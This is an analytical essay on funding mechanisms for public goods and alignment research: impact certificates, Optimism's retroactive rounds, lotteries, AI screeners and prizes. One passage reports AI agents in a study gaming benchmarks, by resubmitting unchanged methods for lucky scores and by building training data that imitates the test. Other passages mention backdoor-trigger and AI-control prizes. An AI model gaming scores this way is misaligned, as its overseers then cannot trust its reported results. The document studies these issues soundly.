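The 2024 round came closest to testing whether certificates bring in independent judgment. Alexander received 351 proposals for ACX Grants and gave $1.35 million to 33 of them. Applicants who had not received a grant could then offer certificates to investors. More than 50 did, and 12 of them reached their minimum funding, with about $50,000 in total from investors.

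All 12 were therefore projects that a grantmaker had passed over. Astral Codex Ten gives the reasons for a few. Alexander doubted that a plan to turn hybrid cars into emergency generators would help anyone except its inventor, felt unqualified to assess a platform for migrants starting small businesses, and feared public anger over a proposal to hand out copies of the Harry Potter novel in Bangalore. All three reached their minimum funding, according to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*.

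These investors made up for the limits of one grantmaker's knowledge, budget and willingness to take risks. That is useful, but it is a much smaller achievement than overturning a whole field's belief. The Harry Potter project was hardly unorthodox in the investors' circles, and Alexander had suggested that another effective altruism fund might pay for it. Investors also had a weaker selection of proposals than an ordinary grant round offers, because the obviously good ones had already been taken.

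Roughly a third of the early money came from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi. Halfway through, Manifund saw that few people were investing and recruited 24 "micro-regrantors", giving each a $500 budget funded by Makiievskyi. He later gave one of them another $5,000, and together they allocated about $17,000. Makiievskyi is also listed among the funders of ACX Grants 2025, which had promised to consider buying the results.

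The decisions were spread more widely than the money. The micro-regrantors wrote detailed comments, and most enjoyed the work. But several found the market extremely confusing, and some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit, even though they could only give it away. Most projects needed far more than $500, so a micro-regrantor with an unusual opinion had to persuade others before the project could start.

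### Familiar buyers

Manifund had looked for retro funders in fields such as biology and social science, outside the usual areas of effective altruism. The five that Manifund (2024) announced were Alexander's next grant round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and three funds from one organisation, EA Funds. Those three are the Long-Term Future Fund, a fund for animal welfare and a fund for the effective altruism movement itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund were already making grants in AI safety, so an alignment project that their reviewers disliked in advance would have had to persuade much the same people afterwards.

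Alexander warned investors that most of the five funders had narrow interests, so a given project might have only one or two possible buyers.

The funders agreed to judge results by the criteria they used for proposals. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, the Long-Term Future Fund would give $20,000 to an AI safety conference that it thinks has a 50% chance of going well. If the conference goes well, the fund would pay $40,000 for the certificate. An investor who puts the chance at 80% can therefore profit from being right, but one who thinks the fund undervalues conferences cannot profit from that view, because the payment depends on the fund's own values.

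Readers of Manifund's announcement disagreed about whether investors could judge proposals better than the funders. One, who was also a micro-regrantor, noted that Alexander had already declined these proposals. An investor who made money from Alexander's later purchases would therefore have shown better judgment by Alexander's own standards, the reader argued, but few investors were likely to predict a funder's opinion better than the funder could. Another complained that nobody had decided how the funders would set their prices. Manifund replied that this was up to each funder.

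### The purchases promised for 2025

The purchases would have shown who was right. Manifund planned to send the funders reports on each project at the end of 2024, and the funders would then make offers. Alexander would not buy any certificate that had fallen below half its starting price.

In October 2025, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), "I haven't gotten to the impact certificates yet", and promised an announcement once he had. He did not make clear whether he meant buying the 2024 certificates or opening a new market. Neither appears to have happened. Manifund lists the 2024 round among its impact markets but no 2025 round, and none of the other four funders seems to have announced a purchase.

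The investors had bought about a quarter of the shares, at prices that valued the 12 projects at $200,000 in total. To break even, they needed the projects to sell for about that much, or 15% of what Alexander had given in direct grants. By late 2025, Alexander had other uses for the money. ACX Grants had just turned down 612 of 654 applicants, some for lack of funds. Alexander had pledged to consider certificates on an equal footing with new proposals. But a new grant makes something happen, while buying an old certificate mainly shows future investors that the buyer keeps such promises, which a funder has little reason to do if it plans no further market.

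### Manifund's second thoughts

By May 2024, Manifund could not identify any case in which certificates had led to better funding decisions. By 2026, Chen had given up on the plan to prove the idea through small trials. Chen had offered to lead a session on the future of impact markets at a conference where Christiano, Alexander and Habryka were speaking, but nobody signed up.

Chen's explanation is that small markets aren't worth the complication. They need people who can assess an early project as a start-up investor would, and few people can. The 12 projects in 2024 raised about $4,000 each. A micro-regrantor who doubled a $500 stake would have gained $500 to give away, a small reward for days of research and a wait of a year or more. Chen is somewhat hopeful that language models will make unusual projects easier to price.

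Chen now recommends that many founders set up an ordinary company. A small funder such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund could buy shares in it, and a large one such as Coefficient Giving could later award it a prize or buy its services. Company law already sets out who owns what and how investors get paid, whereas certificates need new rules for both. This would solve the accounting problem, but a company that depends on a prize from Coefficient Giving still needs the approval of the field's largest funder. A company with paying customers would be more independent, though customers seldom pay for benefits that go mostly to other people. Many AI safety organisations are also nonprofits, which have no shares to sell.

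Commenters suggested narrower schemes. One proposed limiting a market to graduates of a single fellowship, so participants could be more confident of being paid. Chen thought this reasonable, but noted that a market restricted far enough becomes a prize. The limit would also exclude anyone the fellowship's selectors had rejected. The same commenter proposed paying generously for large pieces of finished work and giving successful grantees extra money to use as they liked. Chen believes Coefficient Giving is doing the latter more often.

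The micro-regrantor who doubted that investors could outguess funders thought a market might work better for new charities in global health. Established charities in that field have measured results, so an investor could back a new charity and collect a reward if it was outperforming them after five years. Major funders would then have a better charity to give to. Their standard of success would also be less subjective than five judges' opinions of a class in Maryland.

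Another proposal was to have many more buyers. A commenter on the 2023 results argued that investors demand extra payment for the risk that a single buyer has odd tastes, and that this risk averages out when a project has many potential buyers. Investors could then judge whether a project was good instead of studying one funder's habits. This was hardly possible in 2024, when three of the five buyers came from one organisation.

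Chen still regards impact markets as the best way known to coordinate philanthropy at scale, because markets can allocate resources in ways that central planners cannot. Manifund's next demonstrations will use pretend money. It intends to publish estimates of how much good various AI safety funds do, and hopes to persuade donors that its estimates are better than anyone else's. If it succeeds, many of those donors will rely on the same estimates.

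## Whether retroactive funding escapes consensus at scale

Optimism has run the largest trial of retroactive funding. Its network processes transactions for Ethereum users more cheaply than Ethereum does and earns fees from them. Optimism also issues a token called OP and reserved a fifth of the supply, 859 million OP, to reward past work. By August 2026 it had committed 81.4 million of these, according to its *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026). Some rounds paid hundreds of projects, enough to be a serious test of whether people can agree on results more easily than on plans.

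### From ballots to payments

Optimism chose its voters, called badgeholders, for their standing in its community. Each has one vote, however many tokens they own. Their guiding principle is "impact = profit", meaning that contributors should gain as much from the network as they have given it.

On a typical ballot, a badgeholder divides a budget among projects. A rule then combines the ballots into one score per project, and Optimism pays out the budget in proportion to the scores. Optimism changed the rule, or what people voted on, in almost every round.

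| Round | What voters judged | How ballots became payments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | Projects | Sum of the square roots of votes | $1M to 58 projects |
| 2 (2023) | Projects | Average | 195 recipients |
| 3 (2023) | Projects | Median, with at least 17 votes | 30M OP to 501 recipients |
| 4 (2024) | 16 measures of use | Median, with upper and lower limits | 10M OP to over 200 projects |
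| 5 (2024) | Projects in one field per voter | Median | 8M OP to 79 projects |
| Two rounds in 2025 | Formulas | The chosen formula | Budget of 8M OP each |

About two dozen badgeholders took part in the first round. It used quadratic voting, a square-root rule under which 100 tokens on one project count as 10 votes, while 25 tokens on each of four projects give each project 5 votes. A project therefore earns more from broad support than from the intense support of a few people.

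Two voters can exploit this by trading favours. Suppose each has 100 tokens and cares about a different project. If each votes only for their favourite, each project gets √100 = 10 votes. If both split their tokens evenly between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study partly funded by Optimism, suggests changing the voters often so that nobody can count on a favour being returned.

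The second round used a plain average. Voters had to assign a figure to each of about 200 projects with few tools, and some voters shared spreadsheets rating their favourites.

### Ninety seconds per project

Round 3 was much larger. It drew 1,594 applications, many of them spam, and 643 reached the 145 badgeholders. *RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024), Optimism's own review, reports that the median badgeholder spent 16 hours on the round. A badgeholder who divided that time equally among the projects would have had about 90 seconds for each. By comparison, recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round officially had nine minutes per application.

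Retroactive funding benefits from hindsight only if somebody has time to examine the results. Badgeholders chose which projects to vote on, and some chose those they already knew and liked. Applicants reported their own achievements in ways that were hard to compare. An unknown project could therefore do excellent work and still receive few votes, much as an unfamiliar proposal can fail with an ordinary grant panel.

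Optimism tried to reduce the work by letting badgeholders publish lists of recommended payments for others to copy. More than half of the 20 most popular lists lacked clear reasons for their figures, and in a handful of cases badgeholders abused the lists to promote their own projects. One voter thought the lists almost certainly led to groupthink. Copying makes a large electorate less useful, because everyone who copies a list repeats its mistakes.

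The 17-vote requirement made the problem worse, because applicants who feared missing it wrote to badgeholders en masse. In a small poll, badgeholders reported receiving more than 15 messages each. According to the review, some people saw the process as a popularity contest.

The payments also varied less than the organisers wanted. A recipient in the top 1% got about 300,000 OP, between six and seven times the median of 45,000. Protocol Guild, a group of more than 100 Ethereum developers, received the largest payment, 660,000 OP, or about 6,000 per person. The 112 people who applied as individuals received an average of about 15,000 OP each.

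Optimism was also unhappy that most of the top 30 recipients served Ethereum as a whole. The 20% of projects that had brought the network the most fee revenue received only 5% of the rewards. Optimism and its voters had different ideas of impact, and seeing the results did not settle the disagreement. The voters may still have been right, since free tools that everyone uses may be valuable despite bringing in little fee revenue.

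### How a lukewarm vote can be worth a fortune

Optimism switched from the average to the median partly because a few extreme votes can move an average a long way. The round 3 rule also ignored blank votes, so voters could assess only projects in their own fields without penalising the others.

The minimum number of votes made the rule produce odd results. Suppose a project needs three votes instead of 17, and voters propose payments in thousands of OP.

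| Votes for the project | Median | Enough votes? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 80 | 85 | No | 0 |
| 90, 80, 10 | 80 | Yes | 80 |
| 90, 80, 10, 5, 5 | 10 | Yes | 10 |

Two enthusiasts can't get the project any money. A third voter who thinks it is worth 10 raises its score from zero to 80. If two more people then vote to give it a little, the score falls to 10, even though they have added to its support. Opponents could lower the score on purpose by casting tiny votes.

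*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) tests the voting rules from the first four rounds for seven desirable properties. The round 3 rule had none of them. For example, more support could reduce a project's payment, and a voter could get a better result by not voting or by misstating their opinion. The round 4 rule had only the property that more support never reduces a project's payment.

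The most important property for shared judgment is proportionality. If a third of the voters give everything to one project, a proportional rule gives that project at least a third of the budget. Suppose two voters give everything to project A, one gives everything to project B, and a project needs two votes. The round 3 rule pays B nothing, but the average used in round 2 would have given it a third. Optimism's rule change made it harder for a few extreme votes to move payments, but it also removed the guarantee that a determined minority could secure a proportional share for its project.

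Once a project had 17 votes, though, the other 128 badgeholders could ignore it without reducing its score. A minority of 12% could therefore back a project effectively, but a minority of 11% could not. The rule protected a lone dissenter less than a golden ticket or the S-process would have.

Briman and colleagues recommend a different rule, which adds imaginary votes to each project and adjusts them until the medians add up to the budget. It has every one of the seven properties except proportionality, at least when there are more than two projects. That makes sense given their task, because they list majority decision-making among Optimism's requirements and note that Optimism treats broad support as a sign of shared community values. Optimism was trying to find the kind of consensus that a funder worried about shared error wants some protection from.

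The same assumption affects their simulations. Each simulated ballot combined, in equal parts, a set of payments common to all voters and a random set specific to that voter. Briman and colleagues treated the common set as the truth. The round 1 and round 2 rules came closest to it, though many of the differences between rules were small. But if real voters all overrated familiar projects, that prejudice would be part of the common set and would be treated as correct.

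Yu and colleagues also simulated attempts to rig the vote, using 133 voters and 374 projects, and found quadratic voting by far the most resistant. Their formulas probably exaggerate the gap, because colluding projects cut nearly all other votes to a tiny amount under the average and median rules but leave other votes unchanged under quadratic voting.

### Measures and experts

In 2024 Optimism held smaller rounds, each limited to one kind of work. In round 4, which covered applications running on its networks, badgeholders chose how much weight to give 16 measures of use rather than voting on individual projects. If a voter gave 60% of the weight to users and 40% to fees, a project with 10% of the users and 5% of the fees would get 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8% of that voter's allocation.

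Voters found this much easier and generally thought the top projects got a fair reward. But the measures missed quality and momentum, and worked poorly for some new kinds of application. Voters also didn't all agree on what mattered, and an analysis by Open Source Observer, the group that supplied the data, found three distinct blocs.

Round 5 returned to voting on projects but grouped badgeholders by expertise and gave each group 20 to 30 projects. It also brought in guest voters. Experts and non-experts chose different projects and divided the money differently, and about 80% of respondents to a later survey preferred the experts' choices.

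This is fairly good evidence that the choice of judges still matters when the work is finished. It is weaker evidence that the experts were right, because people may defer to expertise. Experts also tend to work in the field they judge, so many have ties to the applicants. Optimism had discouraged badgeholders and guest voters from discussing the projects. One participant complained that this handicapped the democratic process, but it also kept the two groups' opinions more independent. Most of the exercises with AI safety researchers did not achieve this.

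The expert round had its own problem with flat payments. Carl Cervone, a co-founder of Open Source Observer, explained that many voters liked to give 1% or 2% to every project that had achieved something and were wary of giving anyone more than 10%. A large project might therefore get a median of 3% to 5%. If the same team split its work into five entries, it could expect 5% to 10% in total.

Open Source Observer saw a different distortion in its own results from round 6, which rewarded work on governance. It received 88,000 OP for reports and analysis, the highest award in the round, but only 36,000 for the data systems behind them, which had taken much more effort. It concluded that voters reward visible work over deeper, longer-term work. Effort isn't the same as impact, so the voters may have been right, but the group had little reason to criticise a process that had just given it the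 highest award.

Cervone reviewed rounds 2 to 5 in *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* and concluded that the largest rounds had turned into popularity contests and that nobody yet had data showing that retroactive funding produced better outcomes. He thought people were good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging by how much, so he wanted to set initial payments by formula and have experts correct them. His group supplies the data for such formulas, so it had an interest in that solution, but Optimism had also blamed a lack of comparable data in its own review.

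### Payment by formula

For the 2025 rounds, Optimism's voters, now called citizens, chose between formulas instead of projects. *Retro Funding S7*, Cervone's proposal for one round, offered them several ways to reward applications for use, growth in deposits and links between networks. A parallel round, described in Optimism's *Retro Funding*, covered developer tools such as compilers and debuggers. Open Source Observer ran the chosen formulas. Each round had six reward periods instead of a single payout, as Cervone explains in *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round*.

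By July 2025 the applications round had paid 6.6 million OP to 200 of its 325 applicants. The largest reward was 37 times the median, compared with about 15 times in round 3. Only a third of the recipients had won money in the corresponding 2024 round, and the top five were all new recipients. Some of them, such as the trading platform Uniswap, were already famous and simply hadn't taken part before. Projects more than a year old received about two thirds of the money.

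A formula scores a project the same way whether or not badgeholders have heard of it, so an obscure team with many users can do well. But a shared metric then takes the place of shared opinion, and if it undervalues a type of work, it does so for every project of that type, as if all the voters had made the same mistake. Financial applications made up only 48 of the 325 applicants but received 52% of the money, partly because the formula rewarded deposits, which financial applications naturally attract.

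Optimism published the formula's code and revised it during the round in response to criticism. Anyone can see what the formula rewards and calculate the effect of changing it, which is an advantage over a panel's private assumptions. Some growing teams began to use the metrics when deciding what to build next. That helps if the metrics capture what the funder wants, but otherwise it steers work towards whatever is easy to count.

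Deposits are also easy to buy. Many recipients spent their OP on incentives for users or on attracting funds, and those funds could then count towards the next month's reward. Optimism wanted more deposits, so this wasn't necessarily cheating. But the formula can't easily separate users who value an application from those who will leave when the payments stop.

### Whether the rewards changed anything

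The rounds were meant to encourage useful work as well as to reward it. In an earlier study, Open Source Observer found that the number of developers had grown more since round 3 in funded open-source projects than in cryptocurrency projects that had never received retroactive funding. However, voters had chosen the funded projects for their success, and successful projects might have kept growing without a reward. Use of funded applications had also risen, but so had activity across similar networks.

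The study did find one sign that teams respond to the prospect of payment. More than 50 projects made their code public to apply for round 4. They may have adopted a lasting habit of openness or just met the entry requirement.

Measuring the effect on developer tools is especially hard, because a compiler's value lies mostly in the software other people build with it. For applications, Open Source Observer could track the value of users' deposits. The table shows the changes from January to June 2025. The Superchain is the group of networks built with Optimism's software, and Arbitrum is a rival network.

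| Group | Change in deposits |
|---|---|
| Projects in the 2025 applications round | +$800M |
| The same projects without Uniswap and Morpho | −$235M |
| The whole Superchain | +$417M |
| Arbitrum | −$580M |
| Ethereum itself | about −$6,000M |

Two large projects account for all of the growth in the first row. The participating projects also gained more than the whole Superchain did, so some of their new deposits probably came from other projects on the same networks.

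Comparing funded with unfunded projects can't show whether the money worked in this round, because the formula paid projects for growing during these months, and the funded group would have grown faster anyway. The comparison with Arbitrum avoids that problem, and the Superchain still did better with Uniswap and Morpho excluded. But other incentive programmes were running at the same time, and the gap with Arbitrum opened only in April.

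Revenue figures are equally easy to misread. In the first half of 2025, Optimism earned 1.17 times what it paid to applications, up from 0.56 times in the period around round 4. The ratio rose even though revenue fell slightly, because Optimism paid out about a third fewer tokens and each token was worth less.

In interviews with dozens of teams, growing teams often said the rewards were decisive for hiring or covering their costs, while mature projects said the rewards rarely changed their plans. Yet nearly half of the money went to projects that were more than a year old and active on several networks. Optimism may therefore have spent a good deal on work that would have happened anyway, which is the waste that critics of retroactive funding had predicted.

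A lottery could have measured the effect much better. Open Source Observer's analysis suggested randomly funding half of the projects that barely qualified and tracking both halves. Optimism has not held a round since.

### Copies on other networks

Filecoin, a data storage network, held its first retroactive round in 2024 and paid nearly 200,000 of its FIL tokens to 99 of 106 eligible projects. Since almost every project received something, voters mainly decided how much each would get. Gitcoin, which develops and promotes tools for this kind of funding, took over one of the voting sites from Optimism's third round and released the software for other communities to use.

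Zcash, a cryptocurrency designed for private payments, still runs such a programme. In September 2026 its coin holders voted on 37 proposals after a 30-day review, according to *Q3 Coinholder-Directed Retroactive Grants Program Voting Now Open!* (2026). The currency's owners therefore decide, instead of a group chosen for its reputation. They may have different prejudices from a panel of insiders, but they share an interest in the coin's price. Their ballot is smaller, so they should have more time for each proposal than Optimism's voters had in round 3.

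### Investors and the pause

Under the 2021 proposal, investors would finance projects early in return for a share of later rewards. It is unclear whether such a market ever formed around Optimism's rounds. Some projects had ordinary venture capital, but those investors had bought into a company and could profit from its customers whether or not badgeholders rewarded it.

Many badgeholders were also suspicious of outside investment. In round 3 they complained that the application form asked about grants and donations but not about venture capital. Some people wanted to exclude projects that had it, and one voter openly gave priority to teams without it. Optimism replied that the programme was supposed to reward impact, not need. But an investor who expects voters to mark a project down for having investors will pay less for a share of its reward, or nothing at all.

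The rewards would have been hard to predict in any case. An investor had to guess whether the project would succeed, which kinds of work the next round would cover, who would vote and how Optimism would count the votes. Regular payments under a published formula removed some of this uncertainty in 2025, but they lasted only six months.

In January 2026 Optimism announced in *Season 9* (2026) that it would pause retroactive funding for at least a year to concentrate on business customers and on its own software, which it called the core public good it provides. It had also concluded from its wider experiments in community funding that coordinating many separate teams was inefficient and did little to decentralise important decisions. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) promised a proposal to use some or all of the roughly 775 million unspent OP for other purposes.

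In June, Optimism also indefinitely suspended the Citizens' House, whose members had voted on the rewards. Its *Governance Update #12* gave low and falling participation as one reason. The August budget still listed 777.6 million OP, more than 90% of the original reserve, as available for future rewards, but forecast no retroactive payments before the end of April 2027.

The pause followed a change in business strategy, so it is only weak evidence against paying for results, but it is much stronger evidence that relying on a single retroactive funder is risky. A team that began work in 2025 expecting a reward in 2026 received nothing from the programme, however good its results were, and anyone who had bought a share of that reward would also have received nothing.

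## Whether alignment research suits these designs

A lottery needs a pool of fundable proposals competing for the same money. Coefficient Giving mostly finds its own grantees, so it usually has no such pool.

Coefficient Giving sometimes asks for applications. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on an open call for technical safety research that closed in April 2025. It would consider funding anything from credits for using AI models to seed money for a new organisation.

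### Which funders could hold a draw

Smaller funders depend more on applications. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the programme of that name made grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, though the institute is unlikely to run a similar one in 2026. The institute also has a Challenge Fund for universities and nonprofits. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, began making grants in 2026.

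| Funder | How projects reach it | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly its own research, with occasional open calls | About $1.8M on average in 2025, across all AI safety work |
| Alignment Project | Open call in 2025 | £50,000 to £1M |
| AISI Challenge Fund | Applications | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Calls for proposals, mainly from academics | About $370,000 on average in 2025 |
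| Long-Term Future Fund | Applications | $5,000 to $200,000 |
| BlueDot Impact | Applications from individuals and new projects | Small, fast grants |
| Lightcone Commons | Rolling applications, with a round every three months | No fixed range |

The best-known lotteries have awarded smaller sums than many grants in alignment research. The British Academy gives £10,000, and New Zealand's Explorer Grants are worth NZ$150,000, which is well under £100,000. The Long-Term Future Fund and BlueDot make grants of a similar size, so they could copy these lotteries most easily. The lotteries provide little evidence about whether donors would accept a draw for a £1 million project.

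The Alignment Project's applicant pool would have suited a lottery. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and invited 101 full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 projects to fund.

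If the institute had drawn lots among the 101, each would have had about a 59% chance of winning. Wang's figures suggest that a draw loses little when so many entrants win. But the draw would have decided only 41 rejections. The first screening produced about 700, 17 times as many, and prejudice among the screeners could have affected any of them.

The institute's staff also helped shortlisted applicants with their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would make AI safer. This probably improved the proposals, but it may also have moved them towards the staff's views. A funder using a lottery to protect unfamiliar ideas could limit such help to budgets and practical plans.

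The range of grant sizes would cause another difficulty for a lottery. A £1 million project uses as much money as twenty £50,000 projects, so a few large winners could exhaust the budget. Separate draws for small and large projects would prevent this.

No alignment funder appears to have awarded grants by lottery. *Lightcone Commons* may be the easiest place to try it, because each funder on the platform submits its own order of preference and nobody can block its choices. A single donor could screen the applications for competence and danger, put those that pass in random order and fund them from the top. The donor would have to write its own entry standard, because the platform has no common score to use as one.

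### AI models as screeners

Screening a large pool of applications takes time, and AI models could read far more of them than people can. Baig and colleagues tested how well models judge proposals, using the 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the other models scored close to chance.

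With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but wrong on most of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Many of the models had this fault, so a panel of them would have repeated it.

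Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. If a funder gave a model its past decisions to learn from, the model could easily reproduce the funder's prejudices.

These results concern proposals and do not show whether anyone can judge finished research. Also, the answer scored as correct for each pair was one researcher's confident preference, which other researchers usually shared. If the whole field made the same mistake, a model that avoided it would have scored lower.

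### Research with a checkable target

Retroactive funding depends on judging results, and some alignment results are easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies ten failures that already have benchmarks, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes).

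Chen and colleagues gave each failure to a team of five AI agents. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to larger models and, in almost every case, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

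The scoring method could serve as a payment rule. For each benchmark, it calculates how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

It then combines the results from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closes half the gap on all three has a geometric mean of 50%. A retro funder could pay in proportion to this figure without relying on anyone's opinion of the method.

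The funder would need to guard against cheating. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in 10 it built training data that imitated the benchmark. People competing for money would be similarly tempted. A funder could reduce the temptation by keeping its final test secret and averaging several runs.

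The experiment also suggests that choosing between proposals matters less when each attempt takes few resources and is easy to score. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. Thirty agent runs that each started from one of these ideas did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which people had ideas. That comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from each attempt and their result was the best of about 150, whereas the people could not revise their ideas.

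An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding training hardware. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. At those prices, a funder can test ten ideas instead of using a panel or a lottery to choose one.

The agents showed shared judgment. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Both habits came from the dominant literature. But on two other failures, the agents changed their usual method when a different one scored better.

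Requiring novelty had mixed results. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected any method that was not novel enough. The winning methods from these runs scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from ordinary runs. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

A measurable target therefore serves much of the purpose of a lottery, since a good score can show that an unpopular method works. But somebody still has to choose the target. The agents had nothing to work on where a failure was too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and if every funder overlooks the same danger, nobody will pay for a test of it.

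### Research whose value is disputed

Other alignment research has no such target. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that nobody can safely put a highly capable AI system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models trained to misbehave, and then have to judge what the results imply about the system they are worried about.

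People may be systematically wrong about this even after the experiments are complete. Bowkis and colleagues count steering research among the tasks that are hard to check. They use "steering" to mean deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough, which is much of a grantmaker's job.

Ten papers may support the same conclusion but all assume the same theory of how models behave. This shared assumption matters to a retroactive funder. Suppose the funder starts with even odds that a technique works, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the technique works. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1.

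Suppose the theory has an 80% chance of being true, the papers provide no evidence about the technique if it is false, and their results don't help to test the theory. The funder's confidence that the technique works should then be 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 90%. The chance that it fails is about one in ten instead of one in a thousand, and an eleventh paper of the same kind would hardly change that. A funder that overlooked the shared assumption would pay too much for the later papers and too little for a project that tested the theory.

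Physicists have usually corrected such errors because later experiments exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this, since a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone discovered the mistake. They are mainly concerned with research by AI agents, which may make especially similar mistakes because they have the same training. If agents produce more of the field's results, retroactive funders will have more evidence to read, but perhaps not much more independent evidence.

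Shared error among funders matters most in alignment research, and retroactive funding helps least there because the results don't show whether the assumption behind the work was true. Lotteries and independent judges suit this research better because they can support several approaches before anyone knows which assumption is right.

Some benefits of alignment grants don't appear in the research results. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes what one grant evaluator looks for in research on AI systems that accept correction. The evaluator would value a $25,000 grant far more for drawing someone from AI capabilities work into alignment than for the project it funded. Few people make this switch easily, and some who do later leave alignment. A retroactive funder that looked only at the finished project would miss this benefit, and one that tried to measure it would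 have to wait years.

### What a prize can specify

A prize avoids some of these problems if its organisers can define success in advance. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and anyone can easily check the solution. By those standards, some parts of AI safety are much better suited to prizes than others.

| Kind of work | Possible prize | Delaney's view |
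|---|---|---|
| Checking how data centres use their chips | A device that restricts a data centre to running AI models, not training them | Most promising |
| AI control | A weak model that catches a stronger model's harmful actions within a computing budget | Plausible |
| Interpretability, the study of how models work inside | Finding the hidden trigger for a model's planted behaviour | Sometimes suitable, but targets may date quickly |
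| Alignment science | A panel's verdict, or an annual prize for the best paper | Hard to specify in technical detail |
| AI policy | None | Probably a poor fit |

The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have already tried the prize for interpretability on a small scale, offering $50,000 to people who could work out the trigger in a model with a planted backdoor. The answers were easy to check because Jane Street had planted the trigger. A developer worried about a real system would not know whether it had a trigger at all, so success in the contest is only indirect evidence that a method would work on such a system.

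An earlier contest, *Prize for alignment research tasks*, asked for tasks that language models could learn in order to help with alignment. Each entry needed 2 to 20 examples of an input paired with the output an ideal model would give. The rules favoured tasks that would help with the hardest parts of the research, such as thinking of good new methods for eliciting a model's knowledge, over tasks such as summarising papers. But experts are most likely to disagree about the ideal output for those harder tasks, so the format made entries easier to compare without settling how useful they were. These two contests provide too little evidence to show whether prizes improve alignment research.

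Delaney also considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, to be paid when a varied panel of safety researchers agrees with great certainty that someone has solved it. Requiring that much certainty would reduce the risk of paying for a mistake, unless the panel members all made the same one. Delaney thinks one big prize at the end is probably not the best approach, because progress is likely to come in many small steps.

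Competition could slow those steps. Teams that hope to win have a reason to hide partial results, failed attempts and useful tools, so rivals waste time repeating their work. Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for people who publish partial results or promising failures. That would help, but the judges would have to decide which failures were promising.

A prize could also bring in new money. Some researchers may not want direct grants from employees of AI companies because accepting them could hurt their reputations. Delaney suggests that these employees could instead endow a prize with clear criteria and let independent judges award it. If the judges came from the usual circle of grantmakers, though, the new money would still be subject to the same opinions.

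Lightcone Commons can reward people for choosing good projects to fund, rather than for doing good research. A funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. Suppose that person gives a project $10,000, and the next funding round allocates $40,000 to the same project. The first $10,000 goes back into the person's budget, and the project gets the other $30,000. The platform also encourages funders to give larger budgets to people whose grants evaluators later rate highly.

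These grantors, like investors in an impact market, do best by predicting the evaluators' opinions. But any participating funder can support the project in the next round, so a grantor with an unusual view has more than one possible buyer. The wait is only about three months, which can help a researcher who needs money now but leaves little time to learn about the results.

### Waiting while AI changes

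A long delay is a particular problem in a field that changes this quickly. The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had all come out within about ten months, so a certificate that took two years to pay would outlast several generations of models. By then, the funder might be judging a solution to a problem that nobody has any more. Delaney warns that interpretability prizes for particular techniques could lose much of their relevance within a year, and cites the decline of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a model's internal activity into simpler parts.

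A funder that judges a result soon after the experiment, by contrast, risks paying for a benefit that doesn't last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive later training on other tasks, and they note that some serious failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days.

A reply to Delaney's post proposes judging each year's work ten times, for ten years of work starting in 2027. One year after the work, a jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most that year to make things go well. New juries would judge the same year's work after two years, three years, and so on up to ten, each awarding another $10 million. The 100 awards would total $1 billion.

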